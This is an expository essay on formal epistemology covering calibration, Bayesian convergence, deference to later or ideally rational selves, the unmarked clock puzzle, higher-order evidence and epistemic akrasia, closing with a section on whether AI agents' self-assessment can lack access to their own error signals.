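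The assumption about feedback also matters. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) explain in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* that a forecaster who does not learn the results as she goes along may coherently doubt her calibration, unless she regards the events as independent. For example, a doctor might have credence 0.90 in each of a hundred diagnoses and not yet have seen any results. She could think it equally likely that about 80 or about 100 are correct. She can therefore suspect that she is overconfident, as long as she also thinks that she may be underconfident.

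### The charge of arrogance

A related theorem by Joseph Doob covers hypotheses whose truth or falsity would be settled by an infinite series of observations, such as coin tosses. Before the first toss, an agent that conditionalizes and has countably additive credences must be certain that its credence in any such hypothesis will approach 1 if the hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false. Like Dawid's theorem, Doob's describes what the agent expects and does not guarantee that its credences will approach the truth.

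Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, argues that the theorem makes a kind of arrogance compulsory ("orgulity" is an old word for pride). No finite number of tosses can prove or refute the hypothesis that, from some point on, the coin always lands the same way up. A long run of heads may persuade an open-minded agent that the sequence has become constant, later tails may change its mind, and this may go on forever. Belot proved that for agents that are open-minded in a precise sense, the sequences on which they fail to reach the truth form a "comeager" set, which is large or typical in a standard mathematical sense, though not a probabilistic one. The agent must nevertheless give credence 0 to the whole set.

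Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues, in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, take Belot to require that agents never be certain that a typical event will not happen, and reply that this requirement defeats itself. For example, someone who believes that a coin is fair must be certain that the share of heads will approach one half, but the sequences in which it doesn't are typical in Belot's sense. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, answer that Belot needs only the weaker premise that agents should sometimes be permitted to doubt that they will reach the truth, so his objection is that Bayesians forbid a reasonable opinion rather than that they fail to require it.

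One way to allow such doubt is to give up countable additivity. The statistician Bruno de Finetti argued that this assumption was too strict because it rules out a fair lottery with one ticket for every whole number. The tickets' probabilities would have to add up to 1, but equal probabilities can only add up to 0 or infinity. In *Bayesian Humility*, Elga (2016) shows that without countable additivity an agent may doubt that its opinions will converge to the truth. Nielsen and Stewart extend the result by proving that an agent can combine any coherent credences about finite runs of tosses with credence 1 in every typical event, including its own failure wherever failure is typical.

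*Deceptive Credences* (2021) objects that some agents described as "modest" give positive probability to becoming ever more certain of a falsehood, and questions whether the word suits them. An agent that recognizes this possibility may be modest about its prospects, but it will be no more cautious if it happens. Weatherson (2015), in *For Bayesians, Rational Modesty Requires Imprecision*, prefers to give up precise credences, and argues that Belot's objection does not extend neatly to agents without them.

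Huttegger (2022), in *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth*, keeps precise credences but gives the endless sequence of tosses a length larger than any ordinary whole number, using a rigorous theory of infinitely large and infinitely small numbers. Every possible sequence then has a probability above 0, though it may be infinitely small. Huttegger proves that the agent can be practically certain of approaching the truth about a hypothesis if and only if it expects the infinitely late tosses to add practically nothing to what the earlier ones reveal about the hypothesis. Otherwise, the agent must give failure a probability more than infinitely small. Whether a hypothesis is within reach of finite evidence therefore depends on the agent's own credences, which seems right for a theory of what the agent should expect of itself.

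These replies to Belot do little to help the sleepless doctor. His examples are hypotheses that no finite evidence can settle, whereas a scan or an autopsy can usually settle a diagnosis. Giving up countable additivity also doesn't affect her credences about any finite number of diagnoses, including her near-certainty about the next 10,000.

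## Deferring to a later or a more rational self

A coherent doctor who knows her own credences cannot think that her present credence in an embolism is too high. But she can compare it with the credence she will have after a night's sleep, or the one she would have in the same position if she were perfectly rational. If she treats that later or more rational self as an expert, she has a standard outside her present state of mind.

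Haim Gaifman's 1988 theory of higher-order probability uses an expert function, which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the probabilities of someone with maximal knowledge. An agent defers to this expert if, supposing that the expert's probability for q is x, the agent's own credence in q is x. *Deference Done Right* lists several things an agent might treat as an expert, including highly rational people, objective chances, and the agent's own current and future credences. Deferring to one's current credences is called Self-Respect. Whether a self deserves deference matters more when it is a later or ideally rational self, because either can disagree with the agent's current self.

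### Reflection

Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984 that a rational agent defers to its later self. His principle, Reflection, is

Cr₀(q | Cr₁(q) = x) = x,

where Cr₀ is the agent's credence now and Cr₁ is its credence at some later time.

Suppose Dr Adams has credence 0.90 in an embolism tonight and will see a scan tomorrow. A visible clot would raise her credence to about 0.99, and a clear scan would lower it to 0.50. If she supposes tonight that her credence tomorrow will be 0.50, she can infer that the scan will be clear. Her credence in an embolism given a clear scan is already 0.50, so she satisfies Reflection. Her credence tonight is also the average of her possible credences tomorrow, weighted by how likely she thinks each is: 0.82 × 0.988 + 0.18 × 0.50 = 0.90.

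Van Fraassen defended the principle with a betting argument. Suppose Adams violates it. She thinks there is an even chance that her credence tomorrow will be 0.90, but on the supposition that it will be, her credence tonight is only 0.70. A bookmaker who knows these figures can offer her three bets, each of which seems fair to her when she accepts it:

- Tonight she sells him, for $70, a ticket that pays $100 if the patient has an embolism. They cancel the sale if her credence tomorrow is not 0.90.
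- Tonight she bets $10 at even odds that her credence tomorrow will be 0.90.
- Tomorrow, if her credence is 0.90, she buys an identical ticket from him for $90.

| | Credence 0.90 tomorrow, embolism | Credence 0.90 tomorrow, no embolism | Some other credence tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket she sells | −$30 | +$70 | $0 |
| Bet on her credence | +$10 | +$10 | −$10 |
| Ticket she buys | +$10 | −$90 | $0 |
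| Total | −$10 | −$10 | −$10 |

She loses $10 whatever happens.

### When the later self is not an expert

The same argument applies to people who have good reason to distrust their later selves. Ulysses knows that the Sirens' song will convince him that steering towards them is safe. He would be foolish to think now, "If I am going to believe that it's safe, then it probably is." Someone about to take a drug that makes people believe they can fly is in a similar position.

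Forgetting causes the same trouble even if the later self reasons perfectly. Suppose Adams eats spaghetti tonight. In a year she will have forgotten this, and her credence that she ate spaghetti on this date will be about 0.10, because she eats it roughly one night in ten. Reflection would require her credence tonight, conditional on having that later credence, to be 0.10 as well, even though she can see the spaghetti in front of her.

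A bookmaker could profit from all of these people, so the argument seems to prove too much. Christensen pointed out in 1991 that a bookmaker could exploit a husband and wife with different credences in the same way, although nobody thinks that married couples have to agree. R. A. Briggs distinguishes sure losses that reveal incoherence from those that reveal self-doubt. Ulysses' losses would reveal self-doubt. He can avoid them without changing his beliefs about the rocks, either by declining the bets or by having his crew tie him to the mast.

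These cases suggest that an agent should defer to a later self only if it expects that self to have learned more, forgotten nothing and reasoned well. Briggs's qualified version of Reflection assumes that the agent is certain it will conditionalize on true evidence. Adam Elga proposed in 2007 that an agent can also defer to someone who reasons well but lacks some of the agent's information, by adopting the credence that person has conditional on the missing information. In the spaghetti case, Adams should adopt the credence her later self would have if reminded of tonight's dinner, which is close to 1.

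Even the qualified principle has a disputed exception. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters put a woman to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday, and if the coin landed tails, they erase her memory of waking and wake her again on Tuesday. Many philosophers think her credence in heads should be 1/2 on Sunday and 1/3 when she wakes on Monday, and she can work this out in advance. By Monday she has lost no memories and made no mistakes, but she no longer knows what day it is. The condition must therefore also require that the later self has not lost track of the time.

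Adams would meet all these conditions after a night's sleep and a look at the scan, but she may not if she expects to be on duty until morning. Either way, tomorrow's opinion comes too late for a decision she has to make tonight.

### The ideally rational self

Christensen (2010), in *Rational Reflection*, considers a different expert, the maximally rational person in the agent's own situation. If Pr(q) is the credence that such a person would have in q, his principle, Rational Reflection, is

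Cr(q | Pr(q) = x) = x.

Two of his examples make Rational Reflection attractive. Ava has credence 0.7 that the next American president will be a Democrat. The evidence is messy, so she doubts that 0.7 is exactly right. But she has no reason to think it too high rather than too low, so she can reasonably keep it. Brayden, a Republican, also has credence 0.7. He then learns he almost always overestimates the chance of unpleasant events and never underestimates it. It seems he should lower his credence. Rational Reflection fits both judgements, because it requires an agent's credence to be the average of the credences it thinks might be rational, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is.

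The principle also allows a kind of doubt that Self-Respect excludes. A doctor with credence 0.90 in an embolism can know that this is her credence and still think that the ideal credence is equally likely to be 0.85 or 0.95. If she learns that it is 0.85, she adopts that credence by conditionalizing. If the nurse's remark convinces her that a perfectly rational doctor in her situation would have credence 0.70, she has a reason to adopt that credence. But to apply the principle, she has to work out for herself what such a doctor would think after 36 hours without sleep.

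### The unmarked clock

Christensen and Elga (2013), in *The puzzle of the unmarked clock and the new rational reflection principle*, both test Rational Reflection with a clock adapted from Timothy Williamson. The clock has an unmarked face and a minute hand that jumps from one whole minute to the next. A person a few feet away can see roughly where the hand is but cannot distinguish neighbouring positions.

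Suppose that when the hand is at n, the rational response is to give credence 1/3 to each of n − 1, n and n + 1. The viewer knows this rule. The hand is at 17, and she rationally gives credence 1/3 to each of 16, 17 and 18. Let H be "the hand is at 16, 17 or 18". Her credence in H is 1, which is rational if the hand is at 17. If it is at 16, she should have spread her credence over 15, 16 and 17, so her credence in H should have been 2/3. It should also have been 2/3 if the hand is at 18. She therefore thinks that her credence in H is certainly not too low and probably too high, which sounds like Brayden's situation, even though she has responded to the clock exactly as she should.

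The conflict is sharper for E, "the hand is at an even number". If the hand is at an even number, both its neighbours are odd, so the rational credence in E is 1/3. If it is at an odd number, both its neighbours are even, so the rational credence in E is 2/3.

| Position she considers possible | Her credence in it | Rational credence in E if the hand is there | Is E true there? |
|---|---|---|---|
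| 16 | 1/3 | 1/3 | Yes |
| 17 | 1/3 | 2/3 | No |
| 18 | 1/3 | 1/3 | Yes |

The rational credence in E is 1/3 exactly when E is true. So if the viewer supposes that the rational credence is 1/3, she should be certain of E, but Rational Reflection would require her credence in E to be 1/3. The principle would also require her present credence in E to be the average of the third column, which is 4/9. Her present credence is actually 2/3, because two of the three positions are even.

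Elga shows that the conflict does not depend on clocks. His version of Rational Reflection concerns complete sets of credences:

Cr(q | P is ideal) = P(q),

where P is any set of credences that the agent thinks might be the ideal one for her situation. Now let q be the claim "P is ideal". The left side must be 1, since the agent is supposing that very claim, so P must also give credence 1 to its being ideal. This holds for every P the agent considers possible. She must therefore be certain that rationality requires her to be certain which credences are rational.

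Elga finds this incredible. The sleepless doctor may have read the laboratory results perfectly, but she would be overconfident to be certain that she had. Williamson's work suggests another argument for the same conclusion, because people can be rationally uncertain what their evidence is, and therefore what it supports. Elga uses "modesty" to mean rational uncertainty about which credences are rational. A modest expert is unsure of being the expert. Christensen's fallback position is that modesty and Rational Reflection are conflicting ideals. Elga objects that this leaves the viewer with no clear answer about what to believe.

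In *Random and Systematic Error in the Puzzle of the Unmarked Clock*, McCutcheon (2018) replies that the clock examples misdescribe ideal agents, who make only random errors and never systematic ones. With random errors the puzzle does seem to disappear. Suppose the hand is equally likely to look one minute early, exactly right or one minute late. When it looks to be at 17, the viewer should again give credence 1/3 to each of 16, 17 and 18. But her rational credences now depend on how the hand looks, so if she knows how it looks, she knows what they are. When the hand looks to be at an odd number, it is really at an even number two-thirds of the time, so her credence of 2/3 in E is well calibrated. This assumes that she can tell exactly how the hand looks to her, which a follower of Williamson would dispute. It also doesn't affect Elga's general proof that any modest agent violates the principle.

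### New Rational Reflection

Elga's solution is to change what the agent learns from the expert. Imagine a panel of three people, one of whom is the true expert. One of them, Sherlock, is himself unsure who the expert is. If you suppose that Sherlock is the expert, you are supposing something he doesn't know, so you should not simply copy his credences. You should ask what he would think if he knew it too. This gives New Rational Reflection:

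Cr(q | P is ideal) = P(q | P is ideal).

Elga adapted the idea behind New Rational Reflection from Ned Hall, who had used it for objective chances in 1994. In a special case, the principle also follows from the more modest premise that anyone who is certain which credences are ideal should have those credences. If an agent is about to learn which credences are ideal and will then conditionalize, it can keep following this rule only if it satisfies New Rational Reflection beforehand.

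Each position of the clock hand makes a different set of credences ideal, so supposing that the credences for 16 are ideal means supposing that the hand is at 16. On that supposition, the viewer's credence in E and the ideal credence in E are both 1. Both sides of the formula are 0 for 17 and 1 for 18. The average is (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 2/3, which is the viewer's actual credence in E.

The new principle still rules out ordinary overconfidence. Elga's Pangloss has credence 0.99 that a round of peace talks will succeed, and thinks that the ideal credence is equally likely to be 0.99 or 0.66. His credence must be the average of his credences on these two suppositions, so he has credence of at least 0.98 in success even on the supposition that the ideal credence is 0.66. Nothing about peace talks could justify that. The clock viewer has credence 1 in H on the supposition that the ideal credence in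 H is 2/3, but she has an excellent reason, because the ideal credence in H is 2/3 only when the hand is at 16 or 18, and H is true in both cases.

Lasonen-Aarnio (2015), in *New Rational Reflection and Internalism about Rationality*, argues that an intuitive way of motivating the principle fails, and that the principle faces counterexamples or, at the least, places substantial and controversial limits on the situations an agent could be in. The formula suggests one such limit, because its right side is defined only if the ideal credences give some probability to their being ideal. The principle therefore gives no guidance about someone whose ideal response to misleading evidence would be certainty that other credences were ideal.

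Lasonen-Aarnio's more general objection is that such principles cover some kinds of uncertainty about rationality but not others. New Rational Reflection gives guidance to an agent that is unsure which credences are ideal, but not to one that is unsure whether the principle itself is a requirement of rationality. Any exact rule for self-doubt will probably have this problem, since the agent can always doubt the rule.

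### Letting the expert decide

*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) raises a different objection, that New Rational Reflection is too weak. In the paper's example, an expert always gives credence 0.8 to the wrong one of two possibilities, a and b, while you give each 0.5. If you suppose that the expert has the credences she has when a is actual, you can infer that a is actual, and she would infer the same if told what her credences were. You therefore satisfy the new principle, although you know that the expert is wrong. The ideal viewer of the unmarked clock is just as bad a guide to E.

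Dorst and colleagues propose that deferring to someone's opinions means being willing to let them make your decisions. Their condition, which they call Value, is that for any decision, you expect to do at least as well by letting the expert's credences settle it as by choosing any option yourself. In their example, anyone offered a $1 bet at even odds on a or b would refuse to let the expert choose, because the expert would be certain to lose.

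Value is equivalent to a principle about estimates, which they call Total Trust:

Est(X | Est\*(X) ≥ t) ≥ t, for every quantity X and every number t.

Here Est(X) is your expected value for X, and Est\*(X) is the expert's. If you suppose that the expert's estimate of X is at least t, your own estimate should be at least t. X can be tomorrow's rainfall, the payoff of a bet, or a number that is 1 if q is true and 0 if q is false, in which case the estimates are credences in q.

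Like the self-trust theorem for logical inductors, Total Trust is an inequality, so it allows for modesty. A modest expert may change her mind on learning that she is the expert, so you cannot expect to end up with exactly her credence. But learning only that she has a high credence in q should normally make q more likely, if anything, so you can safely conclude that your credence should be high too.

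Half of the proof that Value and Total Trust are equivalent is easy to follow. Suppose Total Trust fails because you expect some bet to pay only $8 when the expert's estimate of its payoff is at least $10. Now imagine a choice between the bet and a fixed sum just below $10, close enough that the expert takes the bet exactly when their estimate is at least $10. You would expect to do better by always taking the fixed sum, so you would not let the expert choose.

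The principle has to cover quantities as well as propositions. Kevin Dorst had earlier proposed a version restricted to credences and conditional credences, and conjectured that it was equivalent to Value. A computer search found a counterexample with three possibilities, to which you give credences 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27. A bet pays 29 in the first, −3 in the second and −13 in the third, so your expected payoff is −0.26. The three sets of credences that the expert might have give expected payoffs of 6.9, 0.3 and 0.6. You therefore know that the expert would accept a bet you expect to lose, although you trust her about every proposition.

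The equivalence also improves the betting argument for Reflection. Dorst and colleagues consider a bookmaker who must offer the same bets whatever your later credences turn out to be. He can guarantee a profit from your change of opinion if and only if you do not value your later opinions in their sense. The argument therefore supports Reflection if you are sure your later self will know her own credences, and otherwise it supports only Total Trust.

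Totally trusting an expert is also equivalent to expecting her estimates to be at least as accurate as yours by every reasonable measure. Garrabrant and colleagues similarly hold that a good reasoner should expect its future beliefs about a hard problem to be more accurate than its present ones. The equivalence depends on counting a wide range of measures as reasonable. If only the squared distance between credences and truth counted, you could expect an expert to be more accurate and still violate Total Trust.

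### Two clocks

Total Trust fails on the clock with equal thirds. The ideal credence in E is at least 2/3 only when the hand is at an odd number, so the viewer's credence in E, given that the ideal credence is at least 2/3, is 0. If she let the ideal viewer, whoever that is, place a $1 bet on "even" or "odd" for her, she would certainly lose.

Dorst and colleagues prove a general test for when an expert deserves Total Trust. Each set of credences the expert might have must be a weighted average of what the expert would think if she learned that those credences were hers and the other credences she might have instead. Your own credences must also be an average of the ones the expert might have. Suppose the hand is at 17. If the viewer learned that her credences were ideal, she would be certain of 17. The credences for 16 and 18 cannot enter the average, because they give 1/3 to positions 15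 and 19 respectively, which she rules out. Only certainty about 17 remains, and she isn't certain of 17, so her credences fail the test.

A clock with a different pattern of credences passes the test. Suppose that the rational credence in the true position is still 1/3, but halves with each minute away from it, to 1/6 for each neighbour, 1/12 for the next position on each side, and so on. The rational credences when the true position is 17 are then exactly a weighted average of certainty about 17, with weight 1/5, and the rational credences for 16 and 18, with weight 2/5 each.

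| | Equal thirds | Halving with distance |
|---|---|---|
| Rational credence in E when E is true | 1/3 | 5/9 |
| Rational credence in E when E is false | 2/3 | 4/9 |
| Ideal viewer's bet on "even" or "odd" | Always loses | Always wins |
| Rational Reflection | Violated | Violated |
| New Rational Reflection | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Total Trust | Violated | Satisfied |

Both viewers are equally modest, since each has credence 1/3 that her own credences are the ideal ones. But on the second clock, the ideal credences lean slightly towards the truth.

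Elga remarks that nothing substantial would change in his puzzle if the viewer favoured 12:17 over its neighbours, but whether Total Trust holds depends on the exact pattern. Total Trust would fail for the first clock even with 1 per cent left for the rest of the dial, as in Elga's version, because the ideal viewer would still bet on the wrong side every time. Anyone who thinks that people should always defer to the ideally rational credences, in the sense of Total Trust, must therefore deny that equal thirds could be rational. But it is hard to see why human eyesight should produce one pattern and not the other. Dorst and colleagues leave a similar question open. They note, for example, that an expert who deserves Total Trust and is certain of something must also be certain that the expert is certain of it, and ask what about rational credences could guarantee this.

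I find it more plausible that the ideal credences are sometimes a bad guide.

A viewer who knows the rule for equal thirds can predict that the ideal viewer's bets on E will lose. She has no reason to let the ideal viewer bet for her just because those bets are based on rational credences.

### Trusting a self that is slightly wrong

People usually defer to an expert only on certain questions. They trust a weather forecaster about tomorrow's rain, but not about whether to throw out old bananas. Dorst and colleagues show that Total Trust and Reflection are not always equivalent when deference is limited to a single question, even if the expert is certain of her own credences.

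Suppose Adams thinks that tomorrow's judgement about the embolism will take one of four forms, all equally likely:

| Case | Tomorrow's credence in an embolism | Embolism? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.6 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.6 | No |
| 4 | 0 | No |

Her credence tonight is 0.5 given that tomorrow's credence will be 0.6, so she violates Reflection. She expects her later self to be slightly overconfident in the middle cases. But her credence is 2/3 given that tomorrow's will be at least 0.6, and 1/3 given that it will be at most 0.6. She therefore satisfies Total Trust on this question, and should be happy to let tomorrow's Adams make any decision whose outcome depends only on whether there is an embolism. If tomorrow's credence in the middle cases were above 2/3, Total Trust would fail as well.

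The doctor's sleepless credences fail this test in the hospital's record of 100 diagnoses. Of the 80 diagnoses she made with credence 0.8 or more, 52 were correct, a rate of 0.65. Someone who expects tonight's case to follow that record should not rely on her sleepless credence to settle the treatment. Her record when rested is perfectly calibrated, so anyone who knows no more about the patient than she does can defer to her then.

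## Evidence that one's own reasoning is faulty

The hospital's record gives the sleepless doctor reason to doubt her diagnosis even if her evidence fully supports it. Philosophers often discuss this problem using the example of a pilot.

### The pilot and the altimeter

Christensen, in *Rationality for the Self-Aware*, describes Amelia, who is flying an unpressurized plane and wonders whether she has enough fuel to reach Sitka. She reads her instruments, applies a formula she knows, and becomes confident that she does. Then she notices she is at 11,000 feet, where the risk of hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs judgement, is high. People with hypoxia do not feel impaired, and often feel particularly good. Amelia is in fact unaffected, and her calculation is correct. Christensen adapted the case from an example by Elga, who notes in *Lucky to Be Rational* that real pilots with hypoxia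 have crashed after happily making terrible decisions.

The altitude is higher-order evidence because it bears on Amelia's reasoning and not on the fuel. Given the same readings, formula and altitude, someone with no reason to doubt their own thinking could be highly confident that the readings indicate enough fuel. The effect of this kind of evidence therefore depends on who has it. In a case from Thomas Kelly that Christensen discusses, Alice draws a conclusion from some evidence and tells Ben, who has the same evidence. Ben can use her opinion to check his own reading of the evidence, but Alice cannot count her opinion as further support for her conclusion.

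Richard Feldman compared such cases with ordinary evidence that undermines a belief. Suppose someone believes that a cloth is red because it looks red, and then learns that a red light is shining on it. She should give up the belief, but she has no reason to doubt her reasoning. Things that look red usually are, and she was right to rely on this before she knew about the light. Amelia, by contrast, has to doubt whether the readings ever supported her conclusion. Joshua DiPaolo has pointed out that the red light gives no reason to doubt a belief that the cloth is not red, whereas the altitude would have counted just as much against a calculation that the fuel was too low.

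In Christensen's view, the main difference is that Amelia has to set aside some of her evidence. Otherwise she could argue, "The readings and the formula show that I have enough fuel. That is the answer I got, so the altitude hasn't affected my reasoning." Every step is true, but a hypoxic pilot who got the wrong answer would find the same argument just as convincing. None of the argument's premises assumes that Amelia is unaffected, and the rules of arithmetic are reliable whether she is or not, so it is not circular in the usual ways. Christensen therefore proposes a separate requirement, Independence, that a person should not rely on a piece of her reasoning when judging how reliable it is.

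### The belief must yield

Feldman, Christensen and Sophie Horowitz hold that Amelia should lose confidence that she has enough fuel, even though she calculated correctly. One argument is that it would be reckless of her to fly on to Sitka without checking. Similarly, a doctor who learns that she has taken a drug that distorts reasoning should not prescribe a dose for a critically ill patient until someone else has confirmed it. Christensen argues that the doctor has this duty because the news should make her less confident that the dose is right.

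This position has a cost. In another of Christensen's examples, Amelia passes the time in the air with a note from a reliable friend, which contains two facts:

- A: Karla has a birthday in May if and only if Kayla does not.
- B: Either Kayla has a birthday in May, or the twins Layla and Lola do.

She correctly infers C: if Karla has a birthday in May, so does Layla. Then she looks at the altimeter. She has no new reason to doubt A or B, and since they jointly imply C, the laws of probability require her to be at least as confident of C as of A and B together. As with the proof and the drugged coffee, Christensen thinks she should lose confidence in C anyway. He thinks such conflicts between rules of rationality result naturally from being able to think about one's own thinking.

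Maria Lasonen-Aarnio sees a more serious problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* sets out. Suppose a rule requires people to believe what their evidence implies, except when they have reason to think their reasoning is faulty. A person can also have reason to think she has misapplied the rule and its exception, so the rule needs another exception, and so on. Ranking the rules helps only if no evidence of error can override the highest one. But if some rule can be immune in this way, the original rule might as well have been. Conee, in *Higher-Order Defeat and Withholding Judgment*, replies that some theories on which beliefs must yield to evidence of error escape Lasonen-Aarnio's main argument. He finds that two other problems she raises threaten those theories too, but rejects one of these problems because, he argues, it relies on an unjustifiable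 assumption.

### The correct belief stands

Titelbaum defends the opposite answer in *Rationality's Fixed Point*. His Fixed Point Thesis is that mistakes about what rationality requires are failures of rationality. It does not cover mistakes about ordinary facts, such as what the instruments show. The thesis is surprising because misleading evidence can make almost any other false belief rational.

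Most philosophers accept that it is never rational to have an attitude while believing that rationality forbids it in one's present situation. Titelbaum derives the thesis from this principle, beginning with a special case.

1. Suppose that rationality requires Amelia to be confident about the fuel, but also permits her to believe that it forbids this confidence.
2. Then some rationally permitted state of mind includes the belief that it forbids her confidence.
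3. If this state does not include the confidence, it lacks something that rationality requires.
4. If it does include the confidence, she has an attitude that she believes rationality forbids.
5. Either way, rationality does not permit the state, which contradicts step 2.

Titelbaum gives a second argument for why evidence cannot justify such a mistake. Suppose that a rule of rationality requires people to believe what reliable authorities tell them, and that an authority tells Amelia, "Rationality forbids you to believe what authorities tell you." If she follows the rule, she acquires a belief that she thinks rationality forbids her to have. Exempting testimony that contradicts the rule is not enough, because the authority might add, "Either what I just said is true, or you have no hands." Amelia can see that she has hands, so by simple logic she reaches the same forbidden belief. Titelbaum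 concludes that the rules for testimony, perception and logic all need an exception for anything that contradicts the truth about what rationality requires. He suggests that people can always work out this truth by reflection, and that no experience can outweigh the justification this gives them.

On this view, Amelia should stay confident and reject the doubt. Likewise, if two equally rational people with the same evidence disagree, the one who judged the evidence correctly should keep her opinion.

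The five-step argument alone does not establish this. It shows that the belief and the judgement about it must agree, but not which should change. Christensen could accept its conclusion and still hold that looking at the altimeter changes what rationality requires of Amelia. Her belief that she should no longer be confident would then be true. He conflicts with the Fixed Point Thesis only if it also covers other situations, including Amelia's a minute earlier. Rationality required confidence then, but once warned, Amelia may come to believe that it did not. Titelbaum supports the extension by arguing that people can reflect on any situation as well as on their own, but Amelia now has reason to distrust this kind of reflection.

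### Each belief follows its own evidence

Lasonen-Aarnio, Brian Weatherson and Timothy Williamson have defended a third position, level-splitting. On this view, Amelia should be confident that she has enough fuel, because the readings support this, and she should also think that her calculation was probably wrong, because the altitude supports that. This takes all the evidence into account, and each piece affects only the beliefs it bears on. The result is epistemic akrasia, which means believing something while also believing that one is not justified in believing it. "Akrasia" is the Greek word for acting against one's better judgement.

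In Weatherson's example, Frances correctly believes that she may lie to prevent a serious wrong, until her brilliant professors persuade her that lying is always wrong. Then a man with an axe asks where her flatmate is. Weatherson thinks she should lie and should also believe that lying is wrong. Titelbaum replies that any reason to believe the professors is equally a reason to act as they advise, so it cannot be true both that she should believe lying is wrong and that she should lie.

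Williamson's unmarked clock is a better example. When rational credence is spread equally over three positions, the viewer is certain that the hand is at 16, 17 or 18, but has credence 2/3 that she should be less than certain of this. Titelbaum sets such cases aside because the viewer does not know exactly what her evidence is. Amelia knows what her instruments show, so the clock example does not settle her case.

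The three positions lead to different verdicts depending on whether the pilot calculated correctly:

| Position | She calculated correctly | She calculated incorrectly |
|---|---|---|
| The belief must yield | Lose confidence and doubt the calculation | Lose confidence and doubt the calculation |
| The correct belief stands | Stay confident and reject the doubt | Give up the belief and accept the doubt |
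| Each belief follows its own evidence | Stay confident but doubt the calculation | Give up the belief and doubt the calculation |

The first row is the only one a pilot can follow without already knowing whether she made a mistake. Titelbaum could answer that he is evaluating states of mind rather than giving advice.

### Believing that one was lucky

In *Evidence as a guide to truth*, Horowitz (2014) argues that it is irrational to believe something and also believe that one's evidence does not support it, because this combination licenses bad reasoning and irrational action. Her main example is Sam, a detective who has worked all night and is confident that Lucy stole some jewels. His reliable partner tells him that he almost always misreads evidence late at night. If Sam splits his levels, he will still believe that Lucy is the thief but also believe that his evidence probably does not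 show this.

A version of the pilot case in the Stanford Encyclopedia shows how strange level-splitting is. The pilot, Aisha, knows that her readings support one answer to degree 0.99, either that she has enough fuel or that she doesn't. She concludes, correctly, that she has enough. She then learns that pilots at her altitude get such calculations right only half the time. If she splits her levels, she has credence 0.99 that she has enough fuel and credence 0.50 that the readings indicate the opposite. She must then have credence of at least 0.99 + 0.50 − 1 = 0.49 that her readings are misleading and that she reached the truth only because she also misread them. Without relying on her calculation, she would put the chance of both errors at 0.50 × 0.01, or one in 200.

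If Aisha were akratic, she could also set off across the Pacific. If she reasoned this way on many flights, she could count each conclusion as correct and infer that altitude never affects her, which is a form of bootstrapping.

Horowitz's objection is convincing against level-splitting in the pilot's case, but it doesn't show that akrasia is always irrational. The clock viewer need not think herself lucky, because what she is certain of is true even when her certainty is excessive. In *Epistemic Akrasia* (2022), Christensen argues that akrasia is sometimes rational, and that typical akratic beliefs are irrational for a deeper reason than akrasia itself. But in *Thoroughly Modest Believing* (2026), he argues that we can't defend the clock viewer by appealing to how accurate she expects her beliefs to be.

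Other philosophers disagree about whether rationality always forbids epistemic akrasia. *The rationality of epistemic akrasia* (2021) finds the case for a general ban surprisingly weak. *Epistemic Akrasia and Treacherous Propositions* defends a ban, but objects that the usual arguments focus on odd actions and assertions instead of explaining what is wrong with the akratic beliefs themselves.

### The best feasible disposition

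In *Dispositional Evaluations and Defeat*, Lasonen-Aarnio accepts that something is wrong with a person who ignores a warning that their reasoning is faulty. In her example, Lobelia works through a forensic case in a mountain hut and comes to know that Penelope committed the crime. A friend who specializes in expedition medicine then tells Lobelia that she has hypoxia and that her reasoning was probably flawed. The friend is wrong, and Lobelia keeps her belief.

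On Lasonen-Aarnio's view, Lobelia may still know that Penelope did it. She is open to criticism because of the disposition she shows, meaning her tendency to respond in a certain way across many situations. To evaluate a disposition, Lasonen-Aarnio asks how often it would lead to success, such as knowledge or true belief, in other relevant cases. She then compares it with the alternatives that are feasible for the person. Lobelia could have one of three dispositions:

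- She could keep her beliefs whatever such warnings say. This usually goes badly, because the warnings are usually right.
- She could give up her beliefs whenever she gets such a warning. This does better overall, although she will sometimes lose a correct belief.
- She could give up her beliefs only when the warning is accurate. This would be best, but Lasonen-Aarnio thinks it is not normally feasible for human beings, because Lobelia would have to be sensitive to errors that she had failed to notice.

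Lobelia should therefore give way as a matter of policy. This advice also suits the pilot, whether or not the warning destroys her justification. *No Work for a Theory of Epistemic Dispositions* questions whether dispositions can solve the problems philosophers hoped they would. Even if they can, the policy depends on a factual claim about what a thinker can detect, which may not hold for every kind of thinker.

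### What an AI agent's self-assessment may lack

Agolli (2026) argues in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* that the claim can fail for AI agents. In his main example, an agent examines a software library's source code and correctly infers that an attacker could exploit one of the library's functions. An evaluator with an excellent record warns that investigations like this one are usually defective, but does not identify an error. This time the warning is misleading. The agent's self-assessment, the part that judges whether its conclusions are justified, accepts the warning, but the agent keeps its conclusion anyway, so it is akratic.

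A designer could prevent this with a "veto", a rule that the agent must withdraw any conclusion that fails its self-assessment. Lasonen-Aarnio's argument would support the veto if the agent could not tell accurate warnings from misleading ones. Agolli points out that the agent only has to tell them apart well enough to do better than it would by always heeding the warnings.

He distinguishes the information a system contains, the information it uses in deciding whether to keep a conclusion, and the information available to its self-assessment. People tend to assume that whatever sensitivity a thinker has to its own errors is available when it assesses itself. Agolli cites evidence that language models can be different:

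- Orgad and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier to detect a model's errors from its internal states. On one dataset, it scored 0.85 at separating correct answers from incorrect ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model's own assessment of its answers scored 0.74.
- Kumaran and colleagues (2025) measured a model's confidence by the probabilities it gave to the words of its answer. Below a certain level of confidence, the model was very sensitive to contrary advice. Above that level, it abruptly became resistant.
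- Lindsey (2025) inserted representations of known concepts into models' internal states and asked the models about those states. The most capable models succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials under the best conditions.

Agolli calls an agent "dissociated" if the process that keeps or abandons its conclusions uses an internal signal of whether its reasoning was sound, but when the agent assesses itself, it has access to neither this signal nor evidence of how well that process works.

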